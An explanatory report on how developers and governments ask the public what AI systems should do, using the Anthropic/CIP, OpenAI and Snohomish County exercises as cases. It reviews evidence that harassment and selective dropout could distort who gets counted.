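# Public input on AI values under intimidation and selective dropout

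## How the public is asked what AI should do

Value elicitation means asking people what an AI system should do or avoid, to use their answers in the system's rules or training. A company that builds a chatbot has to settle many questions on which sensible people differ, such as whether the chatbot should take a side on a contested policy, how firmly it should correct a conspiracy theory, and how much it should help with something legal but unkind. A small group of employees usually settles these questions. Governments must also decide how their own offices may use AI. Since 2023, a few developers and, more recently, a few governments have asked samples of the public such questions.

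The argument for asking the public is that a sample can represent everyone else. If a thousand people who resemble the country want a chatbot to give both sides of an argument, the developer can defend that rule as the public's view, which it could not do for a rule written by three of its staff. But this works only if the people whose answers are counted still resemble the country. Many of those invited will not reply. Some participants may leave because a stranger has threatened them, or stay and say only what is safe. One person may also open fifty accounts and be counted as fifty people.

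Organisers have mostly used three methods: online votes on proposed rules, surveys, and citizens' assemblies. A recent case of each shows how it works and where someone could interfere with it.

### Online voting on proposed rules

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation that works on public input into technology, asked about a thousand Americans to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles such as "choose the response that is most respectful". These principles help determine which of two candidate answers the model learns to prefer. The researchers wanted a constitution drawn from statements that members of the public had proposed and voted on.

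The survey company PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not match on race because they depended on the categories PureSpectrum tracked. They excluded anyone who had neither read news about generative AI nor talked about it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Huang and colleagues thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But if that figure is a fair guide, the filter excluded as many as four in ten adults. The paper's main text does not report how many people the filter turned away or how many started but did not finish.

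Participants used a modified version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements to show the format. Participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding one. This requirement reduced duplicates and nonsense. It would also slow anyone trying to flood the site, although Huang and colleagues do not present it as a defence.

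The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, hateful, irrelevant or unintelligible statements, which left 275. They ranked these with a formula that favours agreement across opinion groups, and went down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one of which came from the public. The constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, for instance for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. Oddly, it was two to three percentage points worse at mirroring Americans' political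 opinions, which the researchers attribute to its declining more often to give an opinion. The public's answers were used to train a research model, but Huang and colleagues report no change to the constitution of Anthropic's commercial product.

The researchers collected no names, identified participants by random numbers, and left demographic information out of their analysis to protect privacy. They provided a feedback form for reporting bad experiences, and nobody reported one. Their main text does not discuss harassment of participants or fake accounts. The lack of reports is weak evidence either way, because people who quit in alarm seldom fill in a form and fake participants have no reason to. Without demographic information, the published analysis also cannot show whether some groups took part less than others.

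### Surveys on how a model should answer

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the document with the preferences of about 1,000 people surveyed across 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Respondents could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English, which OpenAI lists as one source of selection bias.

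Few people would read the whole Spec, so OpenAI showed participants conversations instead. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts for which the right behaviour is a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, gave their reasons and scored ready-made criteria for a good answer. They could also write their own criteria. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

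The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of a document that leaves a lot open, and OpenAI notes that another model might interpret it differently. OpenAI also chose the prompts beforehand, which shaped what people could object to.

A model and a researcher each turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The model searched for amendments that would bring the Spec closer to the participants' rankings, while the researcher read the responses and drafted amendments by hand. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. They were less willing to change rules that ranked higher in the Spec's order of precedence. Nobody took the final wording back to the participants.

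This final review by OpenAI's own staff could block changes sought by the public as well as by an outsider who had captured the survey. The reviewers considered whether permissive rules might let users manipulate people on a large scale through the chatbot, but OpenAI's account contains nothing about harassment of respondents or attempts to manipulate the survey.

In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (*CoVal*) released the criteria that the participants had scored and written. Language-model classifiers first removed criteria that ignored the instructions, contradicted themselves, made no sense or had little to do with the prompt. About 15,000 criteria remained, for 986 prompts. For a question from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without getting sued, one criterion requires the model to state a moral objection, and another requires it to keep a neutral tone instead of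 scolding.

The full version of the dataset keeps conflicting criteria. The core version keeps, for most prompts, four highly rated criteria that do not conflict, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants. Condensing the results can therefore remove a minority's views even when its members were recruited and answered every question honestly.

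Few people answered each prompt (about 17 on average), and only the writer of a new criterion rated it. To score an answer against the full version, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating, on a scale from −10 to +10, by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average therefore counts for 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10 (10 × 1 = 10). This weighting is defensible for a dataset meant to preserve unusual opinions. It is harder to defend if some of the writers are fake, because the cleaning rules catch careless answers and a fake participant can write a careful one.

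Hitzig and colleagues later used 140 of the prompts to test whether the scores predicted people's preferences. Of the roughly 1,000 original participants, 685 took part again, along with 297 new ones from 31 countries. Both returning and new participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of comparisons. Because this was a separate study, the third who did not return are not dropouts in the ordinary sense, but the online sample still became rather different within a few months.

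### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group that meets for several days to learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Snohomish County, a Seattle-area county of more than 870,000 people, held one in May and June 2026 on how its government should use AI. The county council had voted 3 to 1 for the idea in July 2025, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). Civic Genius, a programme of the nonprofit National Civic League, ran the assembly, and its director knew of no earlier American assembly on AI.

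Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to addresses in the county. It also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organisations and care providers to reach people without a permanent address, as its director explains in *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. It then used sortition to choose a panel from those who replied. Sortition is a lottery with limits that keep the group similar to the county in age, gender, race and geography. Members received childcare and $500 for about 40 hours of work.

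Sources differ on how many residents took part in the Snohomish County assembly. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* puts the number starting work on 2 May at 40, and the notice for a November event, New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, repeats that figure. But *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 people arrived on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and Sanford's *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (2026) also give 29. Most likely, Civic Genius selected 40 residents, eight never came and three left later. The article that gives the figures of 32 and 29 was sponsored by a company whose chief executive spoke at the assembly, but there is a reason to believe those figures because they are less flattering than the organiser's.

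The panel lost eleven members, more than a quarter of the total. None of these accounts explains why, or mentions alternates, people chosen in advance to fill an empty seat. Most of the eleven left before the first session, when no member had yet heard another's views, and three whole weekends are a lot to ask of anyone, so the losses need not have a sinister cause. It is still a pity that the organisers have not described the people who left, because a vote on the last day shows how much they could have mattered.

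That day the members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass. Of more than 50 proposals, 35 passed, including telling residents when AI has answered their email, leaving final decisions to humans, and setting up an oversight board. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or class of job fell short with 79%.

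If all 29 members voted, 23 were in favour, one short of the 24 required. Had the three who left after the first day stayed and voted yes, the proposal would have passed with 26 of 32 votes, or 81%. With all 40 members present, it would have needed 32 votes, so nine of the eleven missing members would have had to support it. Members had argued a good deal over this proposal, and nobody knows what the missing eleven thought of it.

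The recommendations are advisory. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported that the council recognized the work in July. One of the two councilmembers who sponsored the assembly told Sanford that he hoped to pass as many recommendations as possible, though probably not all. HeraldNet expected the council to explain which it would adopt and why.

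Neither KNKX nor Sanford reports any harassment of members or attempt to manipulate them, and the organiser's page does not mention the subject. To protect the independence of the process, the county sent no staff to address the assembly, which annoyed several members who wanted to question the people they were writing rules for. KNKX agreed to leave names out of its reporting on small-group discussions, but elsewhere in the same article it named six members, gave the occupations of four and quoted some of them on whether they liked AI. A few members were to present the report to the council in person, and New America listed one as a speaker. Presumably all these members were glad to take part publicly, and the process needs members who will talk about it if it is to win public trust. In a more hostile setting, the same coverage would identify members to people who might harass them.

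### From the population to the final rule

All three designs take people through the same stages, though an online exercise may combine several of them. At every stage some people go no further, and each stage can go wrong in its own way.

| Stage | Who is in it | Snohomish County | How the result can go wrong here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Everyone the result claims to speak for | Over 870,000 | A screening question or language requirement quietly narrows it |
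| Invited | Those who receive a letter or link | About 15,250 letters | The list misses some groups, or the link reaches people who should not have it |
| Pool | Those who accept | Not published | People who fear exposure decline; fake participants sign up |
| Panel | Those whom the organisers select | 40 | A fair lottery draws from a pool that is already lopsided |
| Attending | Those who come and stay | 32, then 29 | Threats or ordinary burdens drive out some groups more than others |
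| Candid | Those who say what they think | Unknown | People voice the safe opinion |
| Counted | Those whose answers enter the total | 29, if all voted | Fake participants add votes; the formula or an editor loses a minority |
| Final rule | What the developer or government adopts | 35 recommendations, with the council to decide | Staff or officials drop or rewrite the result |

Small losses at each stage add up. Suppose half the population holds some opinion, and its holders are 10% less likely than everyone else to complete each of four stages: accepting the invitation, turning up, staying to the end and answering candidly. For every 100 people without the opinion who complete all four, about 66 people with it do (100 × 0.9⁴). An even split in the population becomes about 60 to 40 against the opinion in the count. If the opinion has little to do with age, sex or address, the final group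 may still match the census on all three.

Intimidation covers threats, harassment or exposure that make it feel dangerous to take part or speak openly. It mainly leads people to decline to join, leave or keep quiet. It can also affect people who were not targeted. A member who reads what strangers wrote about another member may conclude that the same could happen to them. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people hold back from lawful speech or participation because they fear the consequences.

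Selective dropout occurs when people from some groups, or with some opinions, drop out more often than others, which changes who attends. Suppose a panel of 40 is evenly split on a question and eleven people leave. If they leave from both sides alike, the remaining 29 are still about evenly split, and the organisers lose only some precision. If all eleven come from one side, that side has 9 people left and the other has 20. A campaign of threats can cause this, but so can night shifts and sick children. Organisers therefore don't need to prove bad intent before correcting for the bias.

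Manipulation, as distinct from persuasion, is deliberate, hidden interference with who takes part, what they learn or how the organisers count their answers. The clearest example is fake participants, who join the pool and distort the count. A speaker who hides who is paying him interferes before the count, by influencing what members believe. Intimidation can serve the same end when people frighten off members who are likely to vote against them.

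Open steering differs from hidden steering because participants can see the limits and challenge them, even if the limits are poorly chosen. One member in Snohomish County complained to KNKX that the facilitators had been dismissive of environmental concerns and kept pulling the group back to the set question. The facilitators answered that they had to keep to what the county controls. She and a few others still wrote their environmental recommendations in their own time and got them into the final report as an appendix.

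### How exposed each design is

The designs are vulnerable at nearly opposite ends.

| | Online vote (Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project) | Survey (OpenAI) | Citizens' assembly (Snohomish County) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider identify participants? | Hardly; the researchers held no names | Hardly; the published figures on participants are aggregates | Yes; the press named several |
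| How long do they serve? | Roughly 38 votes each | 5 to 20 prompts | About 40 hours over five weeks |
| Can organisers replace someone who leaves? | Easily | Easily | With difficulty once the learning sessions are over |
| What does an outsider gain by changing the result? | Influence on a research model | Possible influence on a widely used chatbot, subject to internal review | Influence on advice to a county council |

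Participants in an anonymous online vote are hard to threaten, because an attacker does not know who they are and they finish before he could find out. Fake participants can join more easily, because anonymity hides them too, and the organisers have to trust a recruitment company to tell them from real ones. An assembly is harder to infiltrate, since an impostor would have to sit at a table for three weekends while a facilitator and seven other members asked questions. But its members are easier to intimidate. They are few and live nearby, and the process lasts five weeks, which is long enough for someone to learn who they are and wear them down.

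One member of the Snohomish assembly held about 3.4% of the final vote. To hold the same share in the Anthropic exercise, an attacker would have needed to control about 35 of the 1,002 participants. Controlling 35 accounts may be easier than controlling one assembly member if software can run the accounts and nobody checks. The damage those accounts could do depends on how the votes are counted.

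The assembly's biggest problem with dropout is replacing the members who leave. A survey company can replace a lost respondent with someone of the same age and sex the next day. But a member who leaves an assembly after the second weekend has already heard and questioned the experts and drafted proposals with the other members. A newcomer could match that member's demographics but would have missed all of this.

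Few people had much reason to attack any of the three exercises, since there was little to gain, and this probably protected them. In Snohomish County, AI had also not become a partisan issue. The director of Civic Genius said that opinions on AI do not split along party lines, and the councilmember who sponsored the resolution called it a less polarising issue than most. The main text of Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's August account and the press coverage of Snohomish describe no hostile campaign, and no test in which the organisers had someone try to break the process. The lack of reported attacks is therefore as consistent with a weak design that nobody tested as with a sturdy one. HeraldNet reported that an outside body, the Federation for Innovation in Democracy, would independently evaluate the Snohomish assembly.

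### Why the stakes may rise

The stakes of public input on AI may rise. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace. Eleven days later, Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, proposed in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that a citizens' assembly should help slow the pace. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the AI companies and national governments.

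Landemore and Tang start from the problem that AI companies cannot simply slow down, because each fears that its rivals will race ahead. The American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other. Landemore and Tang think this is closer to a stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau, than to the prisoner's dilemma that many people call it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by breaking the agreement whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, the hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have the stag, so he leaves only if he stops trusting the others to stay.

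In a stag hunt, each hunter values the stag at S and a hare at a smaller amount, h. If a hunter thinks there is a probability p that all the others will stay, he does better by staying when p × S is greater than h. If he has ten companions and thinks each is 95% likely to stay, p is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6, so the stag must be worth at least about 1.7 hares for him to wait. Fairly small doubts about each companion therefore leave him with a large doubt about the whole party. Raising p is enough to make staying his better choice, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma he would do better by defecting however much he trusted the others.

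To raise it, Landemore and Tang want verification and a witness that all parties find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators deep access to their systems, which is a start on verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they judge by, so the evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose the assembly as the witness.

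The proposal would give an attacker more to gain, though Washington and Beijing might not accept the word of a randomly chosen group. Swaying the Snohomish assembly might have changed a county's policy on answering email, but an assembly that could slow the AI race would interest companies and intelligence services. Some of its members would presumably live under governments that wanted a particular outcome, and resigning from the panel probably wouldn't put them out of those governments' reach.

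The attacker's task would also be easier. In the county, someone who disliked a recommendation had to change votes. Someone who wanted the race to continue could instead attack the assembly's reputation, because a witness is useful only while every party believes it. A plausible story that one state had pressured its citizens in the room, or that fake participants had filled an online stage of the process, would lower p even if it were false. To answer it, the organisers would need records that a suspicious government would accept, showing who was invited, who left and why, and how the votes were counted.

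Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that assemblies might set limits in advance on what officials may do in an AI emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Officials who expect to be judged could therefore have an interest in who serves on the assembly.

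Time is the other difficulty. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay in *Noema* magazine, describes the ideal as in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading up to a global assembly and preferably combined with local referenda. That would take a few years, which the essay acknowledges may not be available. A hurried organiser would be tempted to save time on identity checks, recruiting alternates and finding out why people left. Snohomish County worked in one language and had no known opponents, yet its first session came ten months after the council's vote and opened with eight seats empty.

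## How abuse and threats make people withdraw

People who leave, keep quiet or decline to join because of a threat first judge how likely they are to be a target, how bad it would be and whether it would reach their family. Concern for family alone can be enough to decide them. Herrick, Thomas and Gerbracht, who study violence against American mayors, describe a Mayor Warshaw who resigned fifteen days after a threat, saying that she and her family no longer felt safe. Other officials stay but give in, and threats led some in Southern California to change a vote, according to TPM's *Threats And Harassment Push Some Public Officials To Quit*.

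The evidence on these steps comes from volunteers, politicians and election staff, and none comes from panels on AI. The strongest evidence records what people did. Surveys of what people have considered doing are more common but weaker, because people can consider resigning without doing it.

### Editors who received a toxic comment

Wikipedia logs the time of every edit, and its volunteer editors leave each other messages on personal "talk pages", so researchers can see what editors do after someone insults them. In *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia*, Smirnov, Oprea and Strohmaier (2023) collected all 57 million comments on the talk pages of 8.5 million editors in six languages, including comments the recipients had since deleted. They scored each comment with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. They counted a comment as toxic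 if it scored at least 0.8 on any of six measures, meaning that about eight in ten human raters would have marked it as toxic.

Smirnov and colleagues compared editors who had received a toxic comment with editors who had received only civil comments and had been about equally active beforehand. They needed this control group because toxic comments are often reactions to an edit, so they tend to arrive when an editor is unusually busy, and activity would fall afterwards even without the toxicity. For each group, they subtracted the number of active days (days with at least one edit) in the 100 days before the comment from the number in the 100 days after. The difference between the two groups' results is the loss associated with toxicity.

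The English Wikipedia lost 1.2 active days per editor among the 36,332 editors who had received a toxic comment. The loss ranged from 0.3 days per editor in Italian to 1.9 in French and was statistically significant in all six languages. The ranking of languages means little because the classifier may be stricter in one than in another.

The figure of one day in a hundred is an average over many editors who ignored the comment and some who never came back. On the English site, 47% of new editors stop after a single edit, whatever anyone writes to them, while only 0.7% of editors who reach 100 edits stop there. Toxic comments were associated with a higher risk of leaving at every stage, and newcomers were especially vulnerable. Those who received one after their first or second edit were 1.8 times less likely to continue. If 53 of every 100 newcomers would normally make a second edit, a drop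 of that size leaves about 29.

Smirnov and colleagues also simulated a more hostile Wikipedia. Each simulated editor had some risk of leaving after every edit, and the researchers raised that risk from the level they had seen after ordinary edits towards the level they had seen after toxic comments. When the risk reached the toxic-comment level, almost no editors remained in the long run. Abuse aimed only at editors' first two edits also cut their numbers considerably. The simulation shows how small risks compound when people face them repeatedly, but it is a poor forecast for a real community because the simulated editors never become hardened to abuse or band together.

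The study's main weakness, which Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge, is that a toxic comment may be part of a longer quarrel, and the quarrel, rather than the comment, may drive the editor away. More severe comments were associated with larger losses, which is consistent with the comments causing the losses, but worse quarrels presumably also produce more severe comments. Classifier errors matter less because they mostly make the estimated loss too small.

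### Mayors who ran again, and those who did not

Daniele, Dipoppa and Pulejo (2023), in *Attacking Women or their Policies?*, used twelve years of reports on threats and violence against Italian local politicians, compiled by the NGO Avviso Pubblico. They compared towns where a woman had narrowly beaten a man for mayor with towns where a man had narrowly beaten a woman. Such towns are alike in most other ways, so a difference in how often people attack the mayor probably comes from the mayor's sex. Attackers targeted the women about three times as often as the men.

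Daniele and colleagues then looked at who stood for office again. Among mayors who had not been attacked, women stood again about as often as men. Among those who had been attacked, 55% of the men stood again, and the women's rate was 49 percentage points lower. The whole difference came from women not running for mayor again. Attacked women were no less likely than attacked men to seek regional or national office, which is consistent with the women fearing people in their own town.

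This effect is very large, but Daniele and colleagues urge caution because the sample has only 74 mayors and attackers do not pick their targets at random, so the close elections no longer guarantee a fair comparison. Attacked men stood again a little more often than other men (55% against 44%), though with only 29 of them this could easily be chance. The version of *Attacking Women or their Policies?* that the *Journal of Politics* has accepted extends the data to fourteen years and still finds attacked women less likely to seek re-election.

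### People who only saw it happen

Far more people see or hear about abuse than suffer it. In a 2015 survey of 3,845 Wikipedia editors, which Smirnov and colleagues cite, 20% of those who had witnessed harassment said they then stopped contributing for a while, 17% thought about stopping and 5% stopped altogether. The 5% figure is probably too low, because most editors who quit for good were no longer on the site to answer.

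The data on Swedish politicians are better. *The Politician's Safety Survey 2025* (Frenzel and Afifi, 2025), from the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention (Brå), went to some 13,300 sitting members of parliament and of regional and municipal assemblies, and about 7,500 answered. During 2024, a quarter of them (25.4%) had suffered threats, harassment, violence, vandalism or theft because of their position. Almost as many (24.8%) had worried that they or someone close to them would become a victim, and among the victims the share was 51.3%.

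Victims therefore account for about 13 of those 24.8 percentage points (0.254 × 51.3), so nearly half of the worried politicians had not been victims that year. Overall, 27.7% said that abuse or the fear of it had affected what they considered or did in the job, compared with 47.3% of victims. By the same arithmetic, non-victims make up an even larger share of this group, more than half, though some of them may have been remembering abuse from before 2024. An organiser who counted only reported incidents would still miss much of the effect.

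People who witness abuse do not necessarily withdraw in large numbers. Alizade, Ellger and colleagues (2026), in *Does political violence undermine descriptive representation?*, matched police records of crimes against politicians with 4,886 party lists for local elections in 2,079 German municipalities. Most of these lists were short of candidates and relied on volunteers, so widespread fear should have had a visible effect on them. In towns with at least one political crime in the year before the election, including poster vandalism, the share of women candidates fell by about 1.7 percentage points. But the fall was not larger where there were more crimes, and attacks on politicians themselves, even severe ones, were not associated with a fall.

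Alizade and colleagues also ran survey experiments with 3,590 people. Everyone read a text about the work of local politicians, and a randomly chosen half also read that crimes against these politicians were rising and saw a graph of the increase. This information made women with a strong interest in politics think running for office was more dangerous, but it didn't make them less willing to run. Men with a strong interest became somewhat less willing to get involved in local politics. The information may have discouraged women with little interest in politics, but the evidence for this comes from one of the three surveys and is only suggestive.

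Hostility toward politicians may also deter people who have never run for office. Graff, Lajevardi and colleagues (2026), in *En ny kalkyl?* ("A new calculation?"), used a national Swedish survey to compare how people see politics with their willingness to take a political post. People who fully agreed that politicians often face hostility were 9 percentage points less willing than people who did not agree at all, after adjustment for age, sex, income, education, party and interest in politics. Believing that supporters of different parties dislike and distrust one another made no difference, so the deterrent seems to be personal danger rather than general animosity.

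The nine-point difference is between the two ends of a four-point scale, so one step corresponds to about 3 points. Of all respondents, 85% already fully or partly agreed. Graff and colleagues also warn that people who follow politics closely are both more aware of the hostility and more eager to serve, which can hide part of the deterrent effect. They adjusted for political interest as well as they could, but a single survey cannot show that the belief causes the reluctance.

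Witnesses who stay may also go quiet, leaving more of the discussion to people who enjoy conflict. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Online discussions* describes an experiment in which Lisa Oswald and other researchers put 520 Americans into six private groups on the discussion site Reddit to talk about 20 political topics over four weeks. Participants who found the discussion toxic or disrespectful were more likely to say nothing, but among those who did post, people with that impression commented more. The most active participants tended to be men with a strong interest in politics. The researchers did not assign hostility at random, so a third factor, such as temperament, might explain both the impression and the behaviour. Paying people $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment led more of them to take part but only moderately reduced the dominance of the most active.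 Asking everyone to be respectful had little effect in groups that were already fairly civil.

### Abused, thinking of leaving, and gone

Reports on harassment often don't distinguish between the share of people who suffer abuse, the share who think about leaving and the share who leave, and few sources give all three figures.

| Group | Suffered abuse | Considered leaving | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
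| Swedish politicians, 2024 (Frenzel and Afifi; Brå) | 25% | A quarter of the victims considered giving up all their posts | Unknown, because the survey covers sitting politicians |
| US local election officials, 2026 (Brennan Center; POLITICO) | 32% | Over half worry that abuse will make it harder to keep or recruit staff | High turnover in closely contested areas, with the causes unknown |
| Wikipedia editors, 2015 (University of Technology Sydney; Smirnov and colleagues) | 38% | 17% of those who witnessed harassment | 5% of the same witnesses, by their own account |

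The Swedish figure on leaving comes from Brå's announcement of the survey, *Var fjärde utsatt politiker överväger att lämna sina politiska uppdrag* (2025). The quarter of victims who considered leaving make up about 6% of all the politicians who answered. Many of them will have stayed. But the survey covered only sitting politicians, so it missed anyone who had already resigned, and 44% of those Brå approached did not answer. Victims may have been more willing to reply than their colleagues, or more tired of the subject, so the direction of that bias is hard to guess. One remedy is to seek out people who left. SKR, the association of Swedish municipalities and regions, interviewed local politicians who had given up posts or seriously considered it because of threats and hatred. Such interviews can explain why people leave, but they don't measure how many do.

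The American figures come from the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute that surveys local election officials. The share of officials who said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse because of their job fell from 38% in 2025 to 32% in 2026. Of the 14% who reported threats, 65% had received one in person, usually at the office. The officials' concern about keeping and recruiting staff is a prediction about other people, so it doesn't measure how many officials plan to leave.

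Turnover figures have the opposite fault, because they show how many officials left but not why. POLITICO's *As threats against public officials rise, election officials head for the exits* (2026) cites the reform group Issue One, which found that 80% of western US counties with a close result in the 2020 presidential election had since changed their chief election official. Turnover was especially high in contested places, where officials face the most scrutiny. This pattern is consistent with threats driving officials out, but officials also retire, and elected officials in contested places may be more likely to lose their posts.

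*Walking the line* (2026), by Egelhofer, Mede and colleagues, gives a good description of the hateful comments, threats, political interference and, in extreme cases, physical assault that scientists can face when they speak in public. It notes that some institutions choose not to support staff under attack because they fear damage to their own reputation. Because it is a commentary by researchers and practitioners, it describes how people lose support but does not estimate how many withdraw.

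### Which groups withdraw most

Dropout becomes selective either because attackers target some groups more often or because some groups react more strongly to the same treatment.

The figures from Frenzel and Afifi can be used to separate, roughly, how often women and men are abused from how strongly they react. In 2024, 26.8% of the women and 24.4% of the men were victims, and 53.4% of the female victims and 42.1% of the male victims said the abuse had affected how they did the job. So about 14 in every 100 women were both abused and affected, compared with about 10 in every 100 men. If the women had reacted as the men did, their figure would have been about 11. Roughly a quarter of the gap therefore comes from more frequent abuse and the rest from a stronger reaction.

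Women may react more strongly because the abuse they face is worse, rather than because they are more sensitive to it. Among victims, 8.9% of women and 5.2% of men reported an incident that included a verbal, written or physical sexual attack. Women also described more of the incidents as frightening. Brå's full Swedish report, *Politikernas trygghetsundersökning 2025* (2025), puts the share described as "fairly frightening" at 32% for women and 20% for men.

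The same pattern holds for politicians with a non-Swedish background. They were about as likely to suffer abuse as others (26.9% against 25.3%), but 61.3% of the victims among them felt worried, compared with 50.0% of other victims. Age groups, by contrast, differed mainly in how likely they were to suffer abuse. Politicians in their thirties were more than two and a half times as likely to suffer it as those aged 70 or over.

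Other research mostly agrees that women withdraw more. *The Gendered Representational Costs of Violence against Politicians* (Håkansson, 2023) found that violence made Swedish women consider leaving politics more often than men. *The cost of doing politics in Ireland* (Buckley, Keenan and Mariani, 2023) found that women who had stood for election in Ireland reported more abuse than men and were more likely to say they had become less willing to stand again. *Representation at Risk* (Håkansson and Lajevardi, 2024) found that immigrant politicians faced more abuse and thought more about leaving. The equal rates of abuse in Brå's latest figures do not fit that finding on abuse, but the greater worry fits the finding on leaving.

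In *Silenced Voices*, Håkansson and Josefsson (2026) analyzed 43,000 responses from five rounds of the Swedish survey. Female politicians and those with an immigrant background were more likely to say they had withdrawn from public debates because of violence, and they avoided a wider range of topics. Women held back particularly on migration and gender equality, according to Uppsala University's *Fear silences women politicians in public debate*.

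The German and Swedish studies of bystanders suggest otherwise. Alizade and colleagues found that the warning discouraged politically interested men more than women, if it discouraged anyone. Graff and colleagues found no sign that under-represented groups were more easily deterred, and people who had grown up outside Europe were the most willing to take a post. But their subgroups were small. Only 126 respondents in the analysis had grown up outside Sweden, so the survey could have missed a sizeable difference.

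Most of this disagreement disappears when targets and bystanders are considered separately. The studies that find women withdrawing more are mainly about people who faced abuse after entering politics, while those that find no gap are about people who had only heard of it. The researchers also counted different things. A party list can keep its share of women if another woman replaces one who leaves, so the share can stay steady even when many individual women withdraw.

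Much less is known about political views. In Sweden the share of victims ranged from 20% in the Centre Party to 33% in the Green Party, so if victims in every party were equally likely to give up, the Greens would lose a larger share of their people. The topic is probably a better guide. Frenzel and Afifi report that politicians most often avoid immigration, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and local disputes over closures and land use. Withdrawal would therefore be a problem for a panel on how a chatbot should discuss immigration, but might not be for one on whether a county should label emails written by AI.

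### Whether assembly members would be harder to drive out

Unlike all these people, members of a citizens' assembly are known to hardly anyone, serve for only a few weeks, and have no career in politics to protect. Being little known and serving briefly make abuse less likely. In the full Swedish report, 50.5% of politicians who thought the public knew them very well had suffered abuse in 2024, compared with 7.1% of those who thought the public did not know them at all. If that 7.1% risk is spread evenly over a year, it comes to less than 1% for each member of a five-week assembly, and most likely no one on a panel of 40 would be abused.

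That estimate holds only while members stay unknown and the subject stays dull. Abuse rose even more steeply with media coverage, from 7.8% of politicians whom the media had not mentioned to 82.8% of those with very heavy coverage. Part of this link exists because attacks on politicians make the news, and because prominent politicians make more enemies through their decisions. Still, a panel that attracts reporters loses some of its protection, mostly in the weeks when its members are deciding.

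If attacked, assembly members are probably easier to drive out than politicians. A mayor who resigns gives up a salary, a position and years of work, while a member in Snohomish County who stopped going would have given up at most $500 and a few weekends. The Wikipedia study shows that people with little invested in a project are the quickest to leave it, and everyone in an assembly is a newcomer. Members also lack a party. EBA's *Why do some politicians withdraw from politics* (2025), a study of Colombia, argues that informal political networks help candidates withstand violence, and an assembly's forty members start as strangers with no such network. They may build one by the third weekend, though, and a member with only a week left may decide to stay until the end.

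Sortition also reaches people who would not go into politics. In the German experiment, the women who stayed willing to run were those already interested in politics. An assembly also tries to recruit women with little interest, the only group of women in whom Alizade and colleagues found signs of deterrence. Some of the people invited will ignore the invitation, and nobody will know why. The loss will probably be smaller than the Swedish and German findings on office-holding suggest, because serving on a panel for five weeks is a much smaller commitment than standing for election.

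When someone threatens one member of a small panel, most of the expected loss comes from the members who witness it. Suppose the panel has 40 members, the target has a 50% chance of leaving, and each of the other 39 has a 5% chance, the share of Wikipedia's witnesses who said they had stopped. The expected loss is 0.5 + 39 × 0.05, or about 2.5 members, and witnesses make up four-fifths of it. Their true chance of leaving could be higher, since they sit in the same room as the target and live in the same county, or lower if they stay to support the target. Losing two or three members could decide a vote as close as the one in Snohomish County.

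Participants in anonymous online exercises are hard to threaten individually, but they are still exposed to the tone of what others write. Polis, the voting site that Anthropic used, has no reply button, so participants can't insult each other directly, but a hostile statement about a group can still appear among the statements they vote on. If people respond as they did on Reddit, some will leave while more combative participants continue, and those who stay will have written a disproportionate share of the statements that are counted.

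## Protecting assembly members from pressure

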